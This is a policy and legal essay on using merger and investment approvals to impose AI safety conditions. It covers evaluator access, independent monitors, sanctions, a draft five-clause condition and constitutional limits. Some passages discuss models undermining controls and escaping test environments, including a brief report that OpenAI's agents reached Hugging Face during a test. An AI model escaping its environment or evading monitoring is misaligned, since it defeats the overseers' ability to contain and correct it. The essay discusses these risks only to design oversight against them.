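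Assessors can also learn much more than they are allowed to publish. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. A deal condition could address this by letting the company redact the public report while the authority receives the full one.

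All of this access has been voluntary. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. One of them, Apollo, will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits of its work. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. If that pledge had been a condition of a deal, an official could have demanded the access that the agreements leave out.

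### Who should do the checking

The approving agency has the clearest authority to act on a breach and doesn't depend on the company for income. It usually lacks the skill to judge safety tests, and it may lack the time for inspections, as the small number of CFIUS site visits suggests. Officials who answer to an elected politician may also become more or less strict when a new politician takes office.

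A specialist government body would judge the tests better. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, both employ people who test frontier models. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need a developer's fees. But both started with access that developers gave voluntarily, and if an institute reported one developer's breach, other developers might give it less access. A condition could partly solve this by giving the institute a right of access to the company it binds.

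An independent monitor paid by the company can place specialists there full time. Anthropic already works with METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Financial independence is hard to achieve when there are so few frontier developers to work for. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below those levels. They also note that even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may soften them to win the next contract.

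The best arrangement is probably for the authority to choose the monitor and pay it from a fund that the authority controls and the company finances. The specialist institute could check a sample of the monitor's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they assessed or with its competitors. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before working for a bank they supervised. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI, and a long wait could deter many of them.

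### Sanctions after the deal closes

The four main sanctions differ in how quickly an authority can use them and how credible a company will find the threat. A rank of 1 means fastest or most credible.

| Sanction | Speed | Credibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | 1 | 2 | A judge needs a precise clause to apply |
| Fine | 2 | 1 | Often too small to matter |
| Reopened approval | 3 | 3 | Investors and employees have relied on the deal |
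| Forced sale | 4 | 4 | Can ruin the business without removing the danger |

In an emergency, an American judge can issue a temporary order within days, although the full case may take years. A weak clause limits what the order can achieve, as the dispute over Ticketmaster's promise to concert venues showed.

A company will believe the threat of a fine because officials can impose one without wrecking the business. Fines can still be slow, as T-Mobile's was. If a condition sets a daily amount in advance, officials only have to prove the breach and don't have to argue about the size of the fine.

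Reopening the approval threatens the company with much greater losses, so officials hesitate to do it. CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal after a material breach. The Justice Department can sue over a completed merger, but it waited 14 years before trying to break up Live Nation and Ticketmaster.

A forced sale is an especially poor remedy for merged AI developers. Within months of the merger, their engineers would know each other's methods, and both research groups might have copies of the same models. Splitting the company could then leave two owners with a dangerous model.

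An authority can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the company to obtain a certificate before it takes a risky step. Delay then hurts the company rather than the authority, as it does before a deal closes. Officials would need the sanctions only if the company went ahead without a certificate.

### A draft for a merger of two frontier developers

Suppose two frontier developers want to merge, and the authority reviewing the deal has the legal power to impose safety conditions. A "covered model" is one that the merged company trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or develops from such a model. The "monitor" is an evaluator that the authority appoints and the company pays for. The condition could have five clauses:

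1. A safety committee whose members own no shares in the company may halt the training, internal use or release of a covered model. The company must comply within 24 hours.
2. The company may not connect a covered model to the internet or release it until the monitor certifies that it has completed the tests in the annex. These must include attempts to escape the company's own isolated test environment.
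3. The company must apply whichever of the two developers' risk thresholds was stricter on the day of the merger. If the monitor finds that a covered model has plausibly crossed a threshold, the company must apply the safeguards for that threshold until the monitor agrees otherwise.
4. The monitor has the same access to systems, staff and records as the company's senior safety researchers. The company must tell the monitor about any model that may have left its test environment or evaded monitoring, within 72 hours of an employee first suspecting it.
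5. Every year the authority may revise the annex and the thresholds on the monitor's advice, after hearing the company. The old terms apply until it does. Each day of breach of any clause costs the company 0.1 percent of its annual revenue. The condition ends after five years unless the authority shows that the risk remains.

| Clause | Is it clear? | Can someone check it? | What is the remedy? |
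|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Halting a model | Yes, once the parties define "internal use" | Yes, from the committee's orders and computing records | Court order and daily fine |
| 2. Tests | Yes, if the annex names each test | Yes, the certificate either exists or doesn't | No connection or release without it; daily fine if the company goes ahead |
| 3. Thresholds | Not fully; the two developers may measure different things | Partly; it depends on the monitor's judgement | Extra safeguards, then daily fine |
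| 4. Access and reporting | Mostly; people may dispute what counts as suspicion | Partly; the monitor can't read logs that don't exist | Daily fine; no certificate while the company refuses access |
| 5. Review and penalty | Yes | Yes, from the authority's decisions and the company's accounts | Court order to pay |

Clause 3 needs the most work. One developer might measure how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, while the other measures how well it answers an expert's questions, so neither threshold would be obviously stricter. The authority should make the companies agree on a single list before the merger closes, while they are in a hurry to settle. The clause's second sentence addresses disputes like the one between METR and Anthropic by placing the burden of doubt on the company.

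The certificate in clause 2 confirms only that the monitor has completed the tests. A model could do badly on them and still receive a certificate, so the authority would be relying on the thresholds or the committee to stop the model. The certificate is deliberately limited because nobody can yet support a promise that a model is safe. The clause also lets a slow monitor hold up a harmless model, so the company should be able to appeal to the authority, which would have ten working days to decide.

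Testing whether a model can escape is risky, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test. The annex should require the monitor to run the first of these tests on machines with no physical connection to other networks.

The fine would be large enough to deter some breaches. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in May 2026, about $47 billion a year, it would be $47 million a day. If releasing a model without a certificate brought in a tenth of the company's sales, about $13 million a day, and the monitor caught half of such breaches, any fine above $26 million a day would on average cost the company more than it gained. But a company that thought an early release would put it permanently ahead of its competitors might still consider $47 million a day worth paying, and the authority would then have to ask a judge to stop it.

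## Whether approval powers may lawfully be used for AI safety

The draft condition for two merging developers depends on the authority having the legal power to impose it, which most American authorities that approve deals probably lack. The main objection to using their powers for AI safety is that legislators granted those powers for other purposes.

People who raise this objection may mean that the statute doesn't allow the condition, that the Constitution forbids it, or that it is a bad way to govern even if lawful. A condition can be open to one of these complaints but not another.

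### What the statutes allow

For forty years, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means and whether it authorizes the agency's action. Congress can still give an agency discretion, in which case judges determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency made a reasoned decision within them.

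If the SEC refused to speed up a developer's registration statement until outside experts had tested the developer's models, it would rely on section 8(a) of the Securities Act, which requires it to consider "the public interest". Two older cases suggest that the SEC would lose in court. In 1976 the Supreme Court considered the same phrase in the federal electricity and gas laws, after civil rights groups asked the Federal Power Commission to act against job discrimination by utilities. The Court held that the phrase took its meaning from the purposes of those laws, so the commission could consider discrimination only where it affected the rates customers paid. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that had reduced their shareholders' voting rights, holding that Congress had not given the SEC that kind of control over corporate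 governance.

By the same reasoning, the SEC could make a developer disclose whether it had tested its models if investors would care about that, but it couldn't make the developer run the tests.

To get any remedy in court, the FTC and the Justice Department would first have to prove harm to competition. They have more freedom in a settlement. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a court-approved settlement can include terms the judge could not have ordered after a trial, provided it stays within the general scope of the case and furthers the aims of the law behind it. A testing requirement might pass if the agency had alleged that the merger would weaken competition over safety, but it would be hard to defend in a case about the price of cloud computing. A judge has to approve the Justice Department's merger settlements, while the FTC approves its own after taking public comments.

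The other obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute. Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* analyses the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs. It finds that, for most justices, the doctrine can apply only if the claimed power is unprecedented, would transform the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. But only three of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs relied on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

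An SEC rule requiring every frontier developer to pass safety tests before listing would probably meet all three criteria. The SEC has no history of judging product safety, and the rule would turn a disclosure regulator into a safety regulator and affect some of the largest share sales ever. A testing clause in one merger settlement is less likely to meet them all, because a single deal may not be significant enough.

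The doctrine may not change many results, though. Notice & Comment counts at least five justices who treat it as a guide to the best reading of a statute rather than an additional requirement, and the SEC would probably lose on an ordinary reading anyway.

The statutory objection is weakest for charity review, because the charitable purpose that the two attorneys general were protecting included safety. *Loper Bright* also doesn't bind state courts when they interpret state law. The objection is of intermediate strength for CFIUS. National security covers some AI dangers, and the law bars most court review of the president's decision to block a deal, but CFIUS must still tie its conditions to the foreign investor.

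### What the Constitution allows

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, officials can't make someone give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permit, a contract or another benefit, even if the officials were free to refuse the benefit altogether. The Supreme Court applied this to property in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida, most of which was wetland. The water authority told him to either build on one acre and protect the rest, or pay to improve public wetlands miles away. He refused, was denied the permit, and sued. The Court held that such a demand must be closely connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it, even if officials ask for money or the owner refuses.

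The Court developed these tests for land, and it may never extend them to corporate deals. If it did, requiring a developer to test its own models would be fairly safe from challenge, since the requirement takes no property and concerns the developer's own risks. Demanding that two merging developers give $1 billion to a public safety institute would look much more like the demand in *Koontz*. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that officials who can be sued over every suggestion they make may stop negotiating and simply refuse, a problem that applies to deals too.

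In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such a threat, if made, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not use their power over a company to punish someone else's views. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

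*Vullo* doesn't prevent a regulator from asking a developer to check whether its model can help make a biological weapon, because the request doesn't suppress an opinion. The case would be a serious obstacle if the regulator hinted that it would approve a merger faster once the developer stopped lobbying for stricter laws.

Testing a model is conduct, but publishing a report about it is speech, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require companies to state plain, uncontroversial facts, but less so when the statement involves an opinion or a moral judgement. An appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that made some companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that had financed armed groups in and around Congo. In 2024 another appeals court ruled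 against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

A developer could use the California case to challenge a condition that it publish its views on catastrophic risk. It would have a weaker argument against a condition that it tell officials, in confidence, how many times a model had escaped its test environment.

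| Condition on a deal | Main constitutional objection | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Unconstitutional condition | Weak |
| Report incidents to officials | Compelled speech | Weak if the report is factual |
| Publish an opinion on catastrophic risk | Compelled speech | Moderate |
| Pay for an unrelated public programme | Unconstitutional condition | Strong, if *Koontz* covers deals |
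| Change a chatbot's political answers | Control of speech | Strong, though courts haven't settled how far model outputs are speech |
| Stop criticizing the government | Coercion and retaliation | Very strong |

### Why courts seldom get to decide

A company in the middle of a deal has little reason to bring any of these cases, because the delay would usually cost it more than the condition. Carlyle and Omnicom both gave in without suing. Companies that settle with the FTC also routinely waive their right to challenge the order in court. That leaves outsiders such as NewsGuard, which have to prove that a condition imposed on another company harmed them.

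Legal scholars have argued for decades about governing through deals. In *Regulation by Deal* (2009), Steven Davidoff and David Zaring studied the American rescues of banks and insurers in the 2008 financial crisis. They found that officials used contracts to avoid some legal constraints and treated the other side's agreement as a source of legitimacy, although the law still set outer limits on the deals.

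In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu argued that informal pressure suits rapidly changing industries, where officials don't yet know enough to write a good rule, but is much harder to justify in settled ones. AI fits his description well. California could ask OpenAI for a committee with power over releases without first working out a rule for every developer, and OpenAI got its recapitalization without a trial. On this view, a settlement is an efficient exchange that both parties prefer to litigation.

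In *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997), Lars Noah objected to agencies that threaten to withhold a benefit to get "voluntary" compliance with something they couldn't order directly. Because the company gives in, no judge considers whether the agency had the power to impose the requirement. The company's consent also doesn't protect competitors, customers or the public, who had no part in the negotiation.

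Noah's argument is stronger where an agency's statute doesn't cover safety at all, because the agency can then impose the condition only if the company agrees. Wu's argument works better for OpenAI's recapitalization, where the attorneys general had a plausible legal claim and published the terms.

### Anthropic's warning about selective treatment

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, but it expected to continue its political advocacy. Companies, particularly government contractors, often warn that policy changes could hurt them, as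 Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out, but Anthropic has more reason than most to do so.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A more serious dispute followed with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

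The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. In June the company was also arguing in Washington against an export control on its models, according to Fortune (2026).

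The government denied that it had punished Anthropic for its opinions. It argued that it could no longer trust the company not to alter its models secretly, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without any public statement. It also pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years, but the government acted only after the company rejected the terms.

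Judge Rita Lin rejected this defence on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had given the company a top secret facility clearance while the two restrictions were in place, and officials had continued to negotiate after declaring it a risk, telling Anthropic that a deal was "very close". Lin also relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms can't involve protected speech. Courts give the government more freedom when it chooses suppliers as a customer than when it regulates, and Lin decided that the measures against Anthropic were regulatory. Approving a deal is even more clearly a regulatory act, so her reasoning should apply there too.

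The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result on 25 September in a case about a separate supply chain law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, explains that the majority called for "more deference" to the Defense Department on national security. The majority held that the law covered Anthropic because of the company's actions, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

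Some disputes in the prospectus are not evidence that officials singled Anthropic out. For example, it lists an FTC inquiry, but CBS News reported in October that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI.

There is no public evidence that officials tried to use Anthropic's listing against it during these disputes. One likely reason is that they would have had to find a fault in its disclosures. Under a test as broad as the one the FCC applied to Skydance's purchase of Paramount, an official could have delayed the listing until Anthropic gave up its two restrictions. Hegseth used his bargaining power to ask for less safety, whereas people who want regulators to have wide discretion over developers' deals usually expect officials to ask for more.

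### A law that names safety as a ground

Critics of improvised conditions mostly prefer that the legislature decide. Congress could pass a statute that makes AI safety a ground for reviewing certain deals, which would answer the *Loper Bright* and major questions objections. It would need at least four parts:

| Part | Possible wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change of control, a sale of model weights, or $3 billion of new shares in a year, at a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Covers private funding rounds; exempts start-ups |
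| Test | The developer is meeting its legal safety duties, and the deal would not make it less able to | Officials can't add aims of their own |
| Deadline | 30 days, with one 30-day extension; silence means approval | Limits what officials can extract by delay |
| Appeal | Written reasons, and a court ruling within 60 days | The company can win while the deal is still possible |

The statute should also require officials to publish their conditions for approval and should forbid them to consider a company's public statements. Congress would have to define the safety duties, since those in force in December 2026 came from state laws.

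Anthropic's defeat at the D.C. Circuit is a warning that a statute on AI safety in deal approvals may have limited effect. Anthropic lost even though the supply chain statute named the risk and provided for an appeal. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority also read the statute broadly, taking "manipulate" to mean little more than operate or control. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. A deal statute that referred only to "unsafe" AI would invite a similarly broad reading, so the statute should list the dangers it covers and state that a contractual limit on how customers use a model isn't one of them.

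One objection is that the review would slow investment. A 60-day safety review might not delay a public listing, since it could run alongside the SEC's, but it would delay private rounds more. If having the money is worth 10 percent a year, a 60-day wait on a $65 billion round like Anthropic's in May would cost about $1.1 billion, or 1.6 percent of the amount raised. A developer could reduce that cost by applying before it needed the money.

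The other objection is that the law would favour large firms. Sacks blamed Anthropic for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, although a start-up might sell for less if its most likely buyers needed approval. The law would do more to favour Google and Meta, which seldom need outside money and so would rarely face a review.

The Senate draft of September 2026 and Amodei's plan both avoid this problem by giving the government a veto over a model instead of over a corporate deal.
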